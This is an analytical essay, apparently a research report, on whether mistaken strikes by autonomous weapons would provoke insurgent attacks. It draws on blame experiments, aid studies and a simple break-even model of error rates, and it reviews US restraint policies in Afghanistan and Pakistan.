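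A single incident also cannot give a rate. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 and launched them in waves. To calculate how often the drones choose the wrong target, someone would need to know how many picked a target and what each one picked. Some failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so their computers might contain some of this information.

### When every weapon makes the same mistake

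Two armies can have the same average error rate but make very different kinds of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 farmers carrying long-handled hoes walk past armed soldiers in a season, and the soldiers have an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking each farmer's hoe for a rifle. The soldiers will misidentify about 20 farmers, in different places and at different times.

Suppose the soldiers were replaced by drones that all run the same software, with a 2 per cent chance that its training left it unable to tell this hoe from a rifle. The average would still be 20 mistakes. But because the drones would all share the flaw if it existed, they would make either no mistakes or 1,000, unless someone stopped them first.

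In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) argues that the damage from a failure depends on how hazardous the task is and how long it takes a person to correct the system. A weapon that needs approval before each attack gives its operator a chance to notice a fault after the first bad target. A supervised weapon keeps attacking until someone intervenes. A weapon that nobody can reach may continue until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type have the same fault, many could fail at once.

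A human supervisor may have very little time to stop a mistaken strike. In April 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. According to CNA's 2018 report, the operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. A radar aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the operator had not been following those reports.

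Scharre assumes an autonomous weapon that works properly under most conditions. Such a weapon may still be brittle, meaning that it could fail badly in a situation its designers did not foresee, where a person might have used common sense. Scharre was writing when autonomous weapons hardly existed, and does not estimate how often a whole fleet would fail in this way.

In a counterinsurgency, how soon someone corrects the fault may depend mostly on how soon the army learns that it has killed civilians. In Kunar, the district police told the soldiers within an hour. In Somalia, US Africa Command said that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had harmed only two civilians, The Intercept (2020) reported. Airwars estimated that far more civilians had died. A command that rejected most reports of civilian harm could leave a faulty program running for months, because its records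 would show hardly any mistakes.

The same uniformity makes a known fault easier to correct. CNA found that new guidance and training in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent in the first year, a good result for a large army. Engineers could correct a fleet's software much faster once they understood the fault, though they would have to check that the correction did not introduce another. An army could also ground every drone of one type as soon as reports suggested a pattern of mistakes, whereas it could hardly withdraw all its infantry.

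CNA analysts tracked by hand what share of NATO operations in Afghanistan harmed civilians each month. In January 2011 they noticed the rates rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. A month would be a long wait with autonomous weapons. If a fleet met 50 farmers carrying hoes each day and attacked all of them, it would hit 1,500 before the monthly figures arrived.

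An army could reduce the risk by requiring two programs, trained on different data, to agree before a weapon fires. Like the second look from another angle, this check would fail if both programs made the same mistake, as they could if nearly everyone with a long, thin object in both sets of training pictures was a fighter. Insurgents might find the shared fault before the army did. Scharre lists deliberate manipulation by an enemy among the causes of failure, and a group that knew which tools the drones misread could draw strikes onto a village that had been helping the army.

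## Whether people would judge a machine's mistake differently

If a drone kills a farmer because its software mistakes his hoe for a rifle, his family may react differently than if a soldier had killed him by the same mistake, even though their loss is the same. People judging a killing usually consider whether anyone meant it, whether anyone tried to avoid it, and who was in charge.

### Accident or indifference

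According to the control principle in philosophy, people deserve blame only for what they could control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she was driving responsibly and had the car checked, but most people would judge the same crash more harshly if she had ignored a rattle for a month.

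Villagers could see a mistake by an autonomous weapon in two ways. If it killed a farmer, a villager might blame a fault in the machine and see no malice in the death, whereas a soldier who shot the farmer might have hated the people he was policing. Or the villager might conclude that the army cared so little about the people there that it didn't have anyone look before the weapon killed them. Both views could be right about the same death, because somebody chose to send a weapon that might kill the farmer, even though nobody chose to kill him.

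Calling a mistaken strike an accident probably becomes less convincing with repetition. Devitt (2022) applies political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between kinds of harm to military AI. Crawford separates genuine accidents from systemic harm, which results from an army's rules, procedures and training, and from harm that an army foresees and accepts. If a drone kills a man because it mistakes his hoe for a weapon, the first such death may be an accident. A second is much harder to excuse if the army knew of the fault and kept using the same software.

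It may also be unclear whom to blame. Matthias argued in a 2004 essay that when a machine that learns does harm, its designers, owners and users may all be blameless. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly be held responsible for a weapon that makes its own decisions, and that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. John Danaher added in 2016 that people will want to punish someone anyway. A bereaved family with no pilot to blame might blame the commander, the manufacturer or the whole foreign army.

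The more accurate a machine is, the more strongly people would have to resent its mistakes, compared with a soldier's, for the difference to matter militarily (2d). In the earlier invented example, soldiers hit the wrong person in five of every 100 strikes and machines in two. If the army used each for the same number of strikes, a machine's mistake would have to provoke 2.5 times as many attacks as a soldier's to cancel out the machine's greater accuracy.

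### Payments and aid after a death

If only the death mattered, nothing the army did afterwards would affect the response. Two studies suggest that it can.

American forces in Iraq made condolence payments to some of the civilians they harmed. Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, compared records of these payments with later insurgent attacks and found that more compensation was associated with fewer attacks. One explanation is that a payment signals that the harm was unintended, because an army that had wanted the victim dead would have little reason to admit what it did and give the family money. The money also helps a family that has lost its main earner, so the payments could reduce attacks even if nobody believed the harm was unintended.

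The Americans did not make these payments at random. Commanders who paid readily may also have been stricter about when their troops could fire, or on better terms with local leaders. Either could have reduced attacks even if the payments had no effect.

*Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (Lyall 2019) has a better comparison. A USAID-funded programme in Afghanistan investigated 1,061 incidents of civilian casualties between 2011 and 2013. It gave aid after about 56 per cent of them, and Lyall argues that the selection was close to random. For up to two years after an incident, insurgents attacked ISAF 23 per cent less in villages that received aid than in those that did not.

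Attacks on Afghan forces and civilians did not fall. If the aid had worked by giving poor men an alternative to fighting, attacks of all kinds should have fallen. A fall only in attacks on ISAF looks more like a change in how villagers felt about the foreigners. Villagers may also have asked the insurgents to leave ISAF alone so that the aid would continue.

The 23 per cent figure is an average over many kinds of incident, so it does not show whether the effect depended on who caused the harm. According to Lyall's online appendix (2019), the programme covered harm caused directly by Coalition operations against insurgents, including bombing, weapons released by accident, and property damage by aircraft. Some evidence about harm by foreigners comes from the Pashtun villages, where harm by ISAF shifted support much more than harm by the Taliban did. Small aid programmes for people ISAF had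 harmed seemed to reverse much, but not all, of the shift towards the Taliban.

An army could also apologise to families and pay them after an autonomous weapon's mistakes, but only if it found out about them. A drone that strikes without a radio link may leave no record. Villagers might doubt an apology if the same drones were still circling overhead.

### Who gets the blame

Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the pilot was an experienced human, while the rest read that it was an autonomous system called EMEX2.

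Respondents thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. But they held the general more responsible for sending the machine than for sending the human, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average responsibility of the general and the pilot together did not change significantly. (The paper's abstract says that people partly excuse humans who work with such systems, which is the opposite of its result for the general.)

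In this experiment, using a machine moved responsibility up the chain of command without reducing the total. A villager who blames "the Americans" for a strike, rather than any particular American, might therefore blame them just as much if software chose the target. But the pilot in the story commits a deliberate war crime, so the experiment can't show whether people would forgive a machine's mistake.

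In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described a more ambiguous death to 282 people. During a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, an armed robot opens fire in circumstances that are "not fully clear", and a girl later dies of her wounds. Some respondents read that the robot had advanced sensors and could recognise and track people with little supervision, while others read about a less capable one. Both groups then rated how much they blamed the robot, the officer who ordered its use and the operator who deployed it.

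| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the more capable robot 0.33 standard deviations more, but did not blame the officer or the operator significantly less. An army could not expect to escape blame by pointing to how capable its robot was. But Dawtry and Callan did not include a version in which a soldier shot the girl, so their results do not show whether people would have blamed the officer more or less for a human's mistake.

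Two studies suggest that blaming a machine can reduce the blame people place on humans. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, who blamed a drone's operator less for mistakes that killed civilians as the drone became more autonomous. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blaming either a human or a machine reduced the blame people placed on the other. How much blame each received depended on whether it had broken a norm, not on whether it was human or machine.

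These results are easier to reconcile with Kneer and Christen's if an operator who no longer chooses the target is less responsible for a mistake, while the general who sent the weapon is no less responsible. Devitt fears that operators will still take the blame for systems they barely control, because society wants someone to be accountable. An official inquiry could blame them even if ordinary people were inclined to excuse them.

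Villagers may not care about any of these individuals. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people judged a person, a company and a robot that had acted in the same way. People blamed the company about as much as the person, so they seem willing to blame an organisation directly. They blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions and, oddly, blamed it less when it had caused harm than when it had not. Perhaps people look harder for a human to hold responsible when someone has been hurt.

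None of these experiments gives good reason to expect that people would blame an army much more or much less for a machine's mistake than for a soldier's. But even a half-point difference in blame on a seven-point scale could lead to no extra attacks, or to several if it came from the few people who were already close to taking up arms.

### What people expect from an autonomous weapon

People might also resent a machine's mistake because they think the army should have known better than to use the machine. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 Americans to estimate how likely two drones were to misidentify their target in the same operation. The average estimate was about 55 per cent for an autonomous drone and 37 per cent for a remotely piloted one. Someone who thinks a weapon is wrong more than half the time will probably think it is reckless to use it, however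 accurate it really is.

In the main experiment, 999 American adults read about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack it with an autonomous drone or a non-autonomous one. Only 7 per cent of the people who received no information about error rates preferred the autonomous drone.

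Telling people that both drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians doubled the odds of their choosing the autonomous one (the share who chose it divided by the share who did not). Telling them that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to do so multiplied those doubled odds by ten. These changes imply that support rose from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent, and then to about 60 per cent. A larger advantage in accuracy made no significant further difference.

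Some people were also told that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from an autonomous drone, but they were no more opposed to using one than the others were.

In 2026 the three researchers and Anja Dahlmann reported a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of misidentification. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

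These findings are better evidence of whether voters would accept autonomous weapons than of how victims would react to them. Voters can compare a drone's average error rate with a pilot's, but a family whose son a drone has just killed has little reason to trust that average, and might be no less angry even if they did.

### The people under the drones

The respondents in these experiments judged the deaths of strangers, and most lived far from any war. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that the three countries they studied are all rich, educated, industrialised and democratic. They also cite research that found small-scale societies differ greatly in how much intentions matter to moral judgement. Where custom demands the same compensation or revenge for an accidental killing as for a deliberate one, it may hardly matter whether a machine could have intended to kill.

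Villagers may also not know whether a person or a machine chose the target. From the ground, an autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one. In Zaporizhzhia, experts had to examine wreckage to work out that nobody had been steering the drone. Most villages have no such experts, so people would rely on the army, the insurgents or rumour. The army would have a reason to blame a software fault. The insurgents would have a reason to say that foreigners were letting robots hunt Muslims, even if a person had approved the strike. The villagers' response could then depend more on whose account they believed than on how the weapon worked.

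*Living Under Drones* (2012) draws on interviews that researchers from law clinics at Stanford and New York University conducted with Pakistanis who had experienced American drone strikes, and who described constant fear of the aircraft overhead. Interviews like these can't show whether people would react differently to an autonomous drone, because the interviewees had lived only under remotely piloted ones.

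They do suggest the answer could depend on what the autonomous weapon replaces. Villagers already cannot see a pilot thousands of miles away, plead with him or take him to the local elders, so replacing him with software might change little from their point of view. Replacing a foot patrol would change more. Soldiers who shoot a farmer can carry him to a hospital, and their officer can visit the family the next day, though soldiers can also insult people in ways a drone cannot.

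### What a field test would need

A direct test would need a war in which one army used both autonomous weapons and weapons that required a person's approval, and recorded which kind carried out each strike. Researchers could then compare what happened after each kind of weapon made a mistake, in places where the death toll and compensation were similar. Jamming might provide useful variation if it forced drones to finish some attacks without an operator. But armies jam most where they expect fighting, so researchers would have to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of being near a battle.

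The test would also need many mistakes. Lyall used more than 1,000 incidents to estimate a difference of 23 per cent. If 7 per cent of strikes hit the wrong person, as a rough estimate for Somalia suggests, an army would have to carry out more than 14,000 strikes to make 1,000 mistakes. That is about 35 times the number of strikes the CIA carried out in Pakistan.

Researchers would have to check the army's records of whether a person or a machine chose the target, and also find out which one villagers believed had chosen it. Endorsement experiments like the one in the Pashtun villages could then measure whom people supported, and the number of tips and attacks over the following months would show whether anger had changed what people did.

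Researchers could run a cheaper experiment without anyone firing a weapon. They could recruit people in Afghanistan, Yemen or north-western Pakistan who have lived under drones and describe the same mistaken killing to all of them. Half, chosen at random, would hear that a pilot had picked the target, and the other half would hear that software had. These are the people whose reactions matter most to a counterinsurgent, though their answers would not show who would join an insurgency or stop informing.

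## What error rates imply for the balance of attacks

Whether using an autonomous weapon would reduce attacks depends on how often it hits the wrong person, how many attacks a correct strike prevents, and how many a mistaken strike provokes. The simple model below combines these quantities. It is only an illustration, because its numbers come from different wars and nobody has estimated all of them for the same war.

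### The break-even share

Call the mistaken-strike share *q*. A correct strike prevents *v* attacks, and a mistaken strike provokes *b*. Strikes reduce attacks overall only if they prevent more than they provoke:

(1 − *q*)*v* > *qb*, which is the same as *q* < *v* ÷ (*v* + *b*)

If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the limit is about 33 per cent. An army could aim almost a third of its strikes at the wrong people and still face fewer attacks than if it had never struck. If *b* is 6, the limit drops to about 8 per cent.

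For a typical incident in Afghanistan, the upper bound was one extra attack over six weeks. The same study also gave a figure of six, which was a miscalculation, but McChrystal's rule of thumb that each death creates ten fighters leads to a similar number. Under that rule, a mistaken strike that kills two people creates twenty fighters. If each takes part in one recorded attack every eighteen months, roughly the rate for Afghan insurgents, they will carry out six or seven attacks in six months.

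The earlier error rates of 7 per cent for American crews in Somalia and 10 per cent for the Lavender list are both well under the 33 per cent threshold, but only the first is under the 8 per cent threshold. The weapon that was wrong about 52 per cent of its targets when it scanned a whole district would exceed both.

The limit also depends on how long attacks are counted. Condra and colleagues expect the capacity effect to fade within two weeks, but revenge takes longer. In Afghanistan, a typical incident led to about 0.2 extra attacks every two weeks from the second month on, which would total about 2.5 over six months if that rate held. Suppose a correct strike prevents 0.5 attacks in the first two weeks and none afterwards, while a mistaken one provokes 2.5 over six months, none of them in the first two weeks. Mistakes would appear to have no effect on attacks after two weeks, but over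 six months the limit on the error rate would be 17 per cent.

No study has measured *v*, so 0.5 is an assumption. The nearest evidence is Mir and Moore's estimate for Pakistan, which implies that each strike prevented roughly one attack at the pace of 2010. But if three-quarters of that effect came from fear of detection, which surveillance drones could also cause, the strikes themselves prevented only about 0.25 attacks each.

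### Attacks that any strike provokes

Lyall's result for flights that dropped nothing suggests that a strike may provoke attacks whoever it kills. Let *r* be the number of those attacks, and let *b* be only the additional attacks that follow a mistake. The condition becomes

*q* < (*v* − *r*) ÷ (*v* + *b*)

With *v* at 0.5, the limits are:

| Extra attacks per mistaken strike (*b*) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 |
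|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | 6% | 2% |

Once *r* reaches 0.5, improving target recognition cannot make strikes reduce the number of attacks. If *r* is 0.6, even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would add 0.1 attacks per strike.

The highest value of *r* in the table, 0.4, is Saeed and Spagat's estimate of how many suicide bombings each drone strike in Pakistan led to in the same week. That estimate is doubtful, but strikes have also met with backlash elsewhere. In April 1986 American aircraft used British airbases to bomb Muammar Qaddafi's compound in Libya, in retaliation for a bombing at a Berlin discotheque. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped in the next three months and took about a year to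 return to their earlier average.

The Libyan case shows that this kind of reaction can fade, and that it can also target an ally that only provided a runway. But attacks only returned to the average, and they would have had to fall below it for a while to offset the extra ones. A one-off raid on a head of state's compound is also weak evidence of how people would react to the hundredth drone strike in the same valley, which might provoke less because they are used to strikes or more because they are sick of them.

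### One campaign of 100 strikes

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10 per cent of them are mistaken. As before, *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, and *r* is 0.1. The 100 strikes provoke ten attacks regardless of whether they are mistaken, and the ten mistakes provoke ten more. The 90 correct strikes prevent 45 attacks. The army therefore faces 25 fewer attacks than if it had not struck.

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at these values.

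| Input | Favourable value | Result | Unfavourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented by a correct strike (*v*) | 1 | 70 fewer | 0.25 | 2.5 fewer |
| Mistaken-strike share (*q*) | 2% | 37 fewer | 30% | 5 more |
| Attacks provoked by any strike (*r*) | 0 | 35 fewer | 0.4 | 5 more |
| Extra attacks per mistaken strike (*b*) | 0.2 | 33 fewer | 2.5 | 10 fewer |

With all four favourable values together, the campaign prevents about 98 attacks. With all four unfavourable ones it adds about 98. (The symmetry is a coincidence.)

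The value of a correct strike, *v*, changes the result most. The ranges are partly a matter of choice, and a *b* of 6 would turn the 25 fewer attacks into 25 more. But the ranking doesn't rest only on the ranges, because *r* applies to all 100 strikes and *v* to 90, while *b* applies to only ten. If the true value of *v* is 0.1 lower than assumed, the army faces nine more attacks, but the same error in *b* changes the total by one. Most of the research is on *b*, which matters least here and would matter more only if mistakes were much more common.

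The effect on tips seems small. Shaver and Shapiro estimate that 0.64 tips are lost per civilian killed, so ten mistaken strikes that each killed two civilians would mean about 13 fewer tips, roughly half of what the median Iraqi province produced in a week. At the Afghan rate of one extra bomb found for every 24 tips, losing those 13 would lead the army to miss about half a bomb.

Counterinsurgents would lose more tips if civilians stayed silent for longer. Civilians in the average Afghan district gave one tip a fortnight, so if a mistaken strike silenced a whole district for six months, counterinsurgents would lose 13 tips. Ten such strikes in ten districts would lose them 130 tips, the equivalent of five or six bombs. Adding these bombs to the attacks above would double-count them, because *b* already includes attacks that happened because civilians stopped informing.

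A campaign that reduces attacks can still hurt more civilians than it spares. Condra and colleagues write that insurgents in Afghanistan killed about one civilian for every four attacks, though their totals work out to one killed or wounded for every seven. Even at the higher rate, preventing 25 attacks would spare about six civilians, while the ten mistaken strikes would have killed or wounded about 20, not counting collateral damage.

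### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

Suppose autonomous weapons halve the share of strikes that are mistaken, to 5 per cent, and because the weapons are cheap, the army doubles its strikes to 200. It still makes ten mistakes. If each strike has the same effects as before, the other 190 prevent 95 attacks. The 200 strikes provoke 20 attacks whether or not they are mistaken, and the ten mistakes provoke another ten. The army therefore faces 65 fewer attacks, compared with 25 fewer before.

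But an army usually attacks its most valuable known targets first. Suppose a correct strike in the second hundred prevents only 0.1 attacks, because the targets are lookouts and porters instead of commanders and bomb-makers.

| | First 100 strikes | Second 100 strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked by any strike | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Provoked by mistakes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Prevented | 47.5 | 9.5 | 57 |
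| Change in attacks | −32.5 | +5.5 | −27 |

The total is only slightly better than the original campaign's 25 fewer attacks. The better weapon would have prevented 7.5 more attacks, but the army lost 5.5 of that gain by using it more. Its commanders would probably not notice the loss, because attacks still fell overall and the weapon was visibly more accurate.

The case for carrying out many strikes is stronger if insurgents replace their losses slowly. Killing 20 bomb-makers in a month might cripple a group that could easily have replaced two. In that case, *v* would rise with the number of strikes, at least up to a point, and doubling that number might more than double the benefit.

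### How mistakes could lead to more mistakes

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but it would rise if mistakes cost the army the tips that guide its strikes.

In the base-rate examples, the same weapon was wrong about 1 per cent of its targets when half the people it assessed were combatants, and 52 per cent when it scanned a whole district. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes at these rates, 90 guided by tips and ten by scanning. About six will be mistaken, five of them from scanning. Each time the army replaces a tip-guided strike with a scanning one, it adds about half a mistake on average.

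Let *g* be the number of further mistakes that one mistake leads to in the next 100 strikes:

*g* = tips lost per mistake × share of tips that would have guided a strike × 0.51

If *g* is below 1, each round of extra mistakes is smaller than the last, and the total approaches the original six divided by (1 − *g*). If *g* is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

| Tips lost per mistake | Share of tips that would have guided a strike | *g* | Mistakes per 100 strikes |
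|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.08 | settle at about 7 |
| 13 | 1 in 10 | 0.67 | settle at about 19 |
| 13 | 1 in 5 | 1.33 | 6, 15, 26, 40, then 52 |

Growth stops at 52 because by then tips no longer guide any strikes. Using the earlier values for attacks, the net effect of every 100 strikes by the army would have changed from about 31 fewer attacks to about 39 more, even though the weapon and its software stayed the same.

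The first row uses roughly the effect measured in Iraq. The other two use the six-month silence, which nobody has observed, and the shares in the second column are invented. The little evidence available therefore points to a weak loop, but it comes from whole provinces, where silence in a few villages would be hard to detect.

Some forces did depend heavily on tips. According to an American military document that Shaver and Shapiro obtained, the Iraqi tips programme supplied 80 per cent of the human sources for the Coalition's Strategic Counterintelligence Directorate and was behind all of its operations. For such a unit, *g* could be much higher than for an air force with its own sensors and radio intercepts.

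The loop occurs only if the army keeps striking when its information gets worse. If the army strikes only when it has a tip, *g* is zero, and it loses some correct strikes but adds no mistakes. An autonomous weapon sent to search a district removes this safeguard unless someone programs it to require outside evidence before it attacks. A fixed monthly quota of strikes would remove the safeguard too, whether people or machines chose the targets.

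Insurgents can also raise or lower the number of tips an army receives. When they killed civilians in Iraq, tips to the Coalition rose, which would offset some of the tips lost to mistaken strikes. Shaver and Shapiro also cite reports that the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call the army. That would worsen an army's targeting even if the army had not yet hit anyone by mistake.

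Nobody has measured the second half of the loop, from tips to mistakes. More tips may lead to more raids and so to fewer insurgent attacks. But Shaver and Shapiro point out that insurgents who fear informers may also replace careful operations with hasty ones, which could kill more civilians.

### Insurgents who want the army to overreact

The arithmetic above assumes that insurgents only react to strikes. Economists and political scientists have built formal models in which insurgents also plan for them.

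*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler 2004) models a government that moves first and chooses how aggressively to weaken a terrorist group. The group then chooses between a normal attack and a "spectacular" one. Aggressive measures weaken the group, but they also create grievances that bring it recruits. If the government is too harsh, the group gains a larger following and may carry out a spectacular attack. A later survey, *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira 2008), describes the result as a dilemma, because too weak a response also encourages spectacular attacks.

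In the break-even model, the army should strike as often as it can if *q* is below the limit and not at all if *q* is above it, because the model assumes that every strike has the same effect. If later strikes are worth less than earlier ones, as in the campaign of 200, there is a best number of strikes, which may be well below the number the army can carry out.

Rosendorff and Sandler also conclude that governments are more likely to overuse aggressive measures when those measures are cheap. Autonomous weapons would reduce both the money spent on each strike and the risk to soldiers, so on this model they would encourage an army to strike too much even if they made fewer mistakes. If the group responds by hitting a softer target abroad, the government that ordered the strikes doesn't suffer the harm, so it strikes more than is good for everyone together.

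*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models an extremist faction competing with a more moderate one for the support of the same population. The extremists consider attacking the government in the hope that its response will radicalise people, either by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives. In the model, this provocation can succeed or fail.

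The second way matters for mistaken strikes because, if people are unsure whether the army cares about them, a strike on the wrong house is evidence that it doesn't. Bueno de Mesquita said in an article from Washington University in St. Louis that governments have to reduce the threat without "signaling a lack of concern for the population's welfare", and that this is especially hard when terrorists operate inside an ethnic or religious enclave. So *b* may depend on what people conclude from a mistake as well as on how many died. One error might do little harm to an army known for checking its targets, but a lot more if villagers had already heard that nobody checks.

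If insurgents gain from mistaken strikes, they have a reason to cause them, so *q* is partly their choice. For example, they can fire from a crowded street and leave before the drone arrives. Carter (2012) tested a related idea in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, using attacks in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004. The paper found that groups used guerrilla attacks to provoke forceful responses and terrorist attacks to avoid them. They tended to avoid responses that would badly damage the group and to provoke those that mostly hurt civilians.

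Western European militants faced police forces and courts, not armed drones, so Carter's results may not hold in a war like Afghanistan's. But the results suggest that an army should expect its error rate to rise after it deploys a weapon, as insurgents learn what makes it fire. A test against opponents who are not trying to fool the weapon would not show this increase.

### When effects do not add up

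The model assumes that ten mistakes provoke ten times as many attacks as one. But Victor Corpus, a communist rebel in the Philippines who later became a general in the army he had fought, told a colleague of Shaver and Shapiro that if you harm one innocent civilian, "that whole area will become your enemy." If he is right, a second mistake in the same area would add few attacks to those the first provoked.

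Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025) consider other possibilities in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*. They start from a type of model that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to describe air warfare, in which the strength of the two sides determines their losses. Later researchers adapted it to insurgencies. In *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, Kress and Szechtman (2009) modelled a small guerrilla group hidden in the population, which the government can fight effectively only with good intelligence.

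Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki ask what happens if insurgent recruitment responds to civilian harm in more complicated ways. In one version, a little harm has almost no effect, but past a threshold recruitment rises steeply, then levels off because nobody is left to recruit. In another, recruitment rises and then falls, because the insurgents run out of resources or because the communities suffering the harm turn against the insurgents or stop caring.

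Suppose a village tolerates two mistakes and each one after that provokes three attacks. Ten mistakes spread over ten villages then provoke none, but ten in one village provoke 24. If Corpus is right, spreading the mistakes is worse, because it makes enemies of ten villages instead of one. Soldiers' errors are scattered, while software repeats the same error wherever people carry the same tool. An army choosing between them would need to know which account is closer to the truth, and it can't learn that from the average number of attacks per mistake.

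Thresholds can also produce sudden changes. In Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki's analysis, more firepower can make the government lose under some conditions, and two wars with identical weapons and populations can end differently if they start with different numbers of fighters. The two researchers derived these possibilities mathematically, without fitting their curves to data from a war, and they warn against assuming without evidence that civilian casualties drive radicalisation.

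### Numbers from different wars

The inputs count different kinds of attack. An attack in the Afghan data may be a few shots at a patrol, while the value of 0.4 for *r* is based on suicide bombings, which killed an average of about 13 people each in Pakistan. A strike that prevents one ambush and provokes one suicide bombing therefore counts as no net change in attacks. Deaths would be a better unit, but most of the studies do not report how many people the extra attacks killed.

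The value of *b* also varies within one war. Condra and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.63 extra attacks in the week after a typical Coalition incident in Sunni parts of Iraq, about three times the estimate for an average Iraqi district. Where an army sends its weapons could therefore matter more than moderately improving their accuracy.

None of these estimates measures the effect of misidentification alone. If a sixth of the Afghan casualties came from events that provoked nobody, such as road accidents, the rest must have provoked a fifth more attacks per casualty than the average. Some of the incidents also killed insurgents. Suppose civilian harm provoked the same reaction in every incident, but half of the incidents were correct strikes that each prevented 0.5 attacks. Those strikes would lower the average effect by 0.25, so if the measured effect were 0.5 extra attacks per incident,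 the true reaction to civilian harm would be 0.75.

*v* could even be negative for strikes on leaders, since Rigterink's comparison of hits and misses suggests that killing a leader makes his group attack more. The same weapon aimed at bomb-makers might have a *v* well above 0.5. To judge whether a weapon's mistakes would outweigh the benefits of its correct strikes, an army would first have to find out what those correct strikes achieve against each kind of target.

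## Whether militaries restrain themselves when civilian harm costs them

An army could continue its strikes even if it knew that the mistaken ones provoke more attacks than the correct ones prevent. American policy since 2009 is the best test of whether armies hold back, because the United States tightened its rules on air strikes twice and later loosened them, and outside groups counted the deaths throughout. People chose the targets in all these cases, but governments now deciding how far to limit autonomous weapons face many of the same pressures.

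### The 2009 order in Afghanistan

In July 2009, soon after taking command, McChrystal issued a tactical directive telling commanders to weigh what an air strike would gain against the civilian deaths it might cause. He warned that they could win fights and still lose the war by alienating Afghans. The directive allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only in narrow circumstances, though troops kept the right to defend themselves when they had no other option.

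The law of war already forbade attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. McChrystal asked for more restraint than the law required, and the reason he gave was the effect of civilian harm on the war.

Civilian deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces then fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, according to the UN mission in Afghanistan, although many more foreign troops were arriving. McChrystal's predecessor had issued a similar order in 2008, which may explain part of the first drop. CNA's finding that harm fell by 20 per cent in the first year fits these counts.

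Lewis's conclusion that the restraint did not appear to harm the mission is harder to check. About 30,000 extra American troops arrived over the same period, and their effect could have hidden modest harm. But analysts reviewing the records would probably have noticed if holding fire had been disastrous, as some of the soldiers near Kandahar believed.

McChrystal acted on experience, without waiting for anyone to measure how much civilian deaths hurt his campaign. Condra and colleagues published their first estimates in July 2010, after he had lost his command. He was also under pressure from the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, who had protested air strikes for years. A foreign army that needs its host's permission to stay has a reason to heed such protests even if the strikes provoke no extra attacks.

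Petraeus's directive kept some of McChrystal's restraint, even though the bombing increased. Both generals still used air power but limited where and when troops could call on it. An army might limit an autonomous weapon in the same way, allowing it on an open mountainside but not among houses.

### Near certainty in Pakistan

In May 2013 President Obama announced a stricter rule for drone strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that they had identified the right target and, separately, that no civilians would die. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed some civilian deaths.

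Fear of strategic harm was one motive for restraint among several. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, mention the fear that civilian deaths would help terrorists recruit, and a 2012 poll in which 94 per cent of Pakistanis thought the strikes killed too many civilians. Obama also credited critics such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, whose "noise, attention, fuss" probably kept officials alert.

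Raman and colleagues estimate that the rule saved about two civilian lives per strike. They used casualty counts from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and a regression discontinuity design with the date as the running variable.

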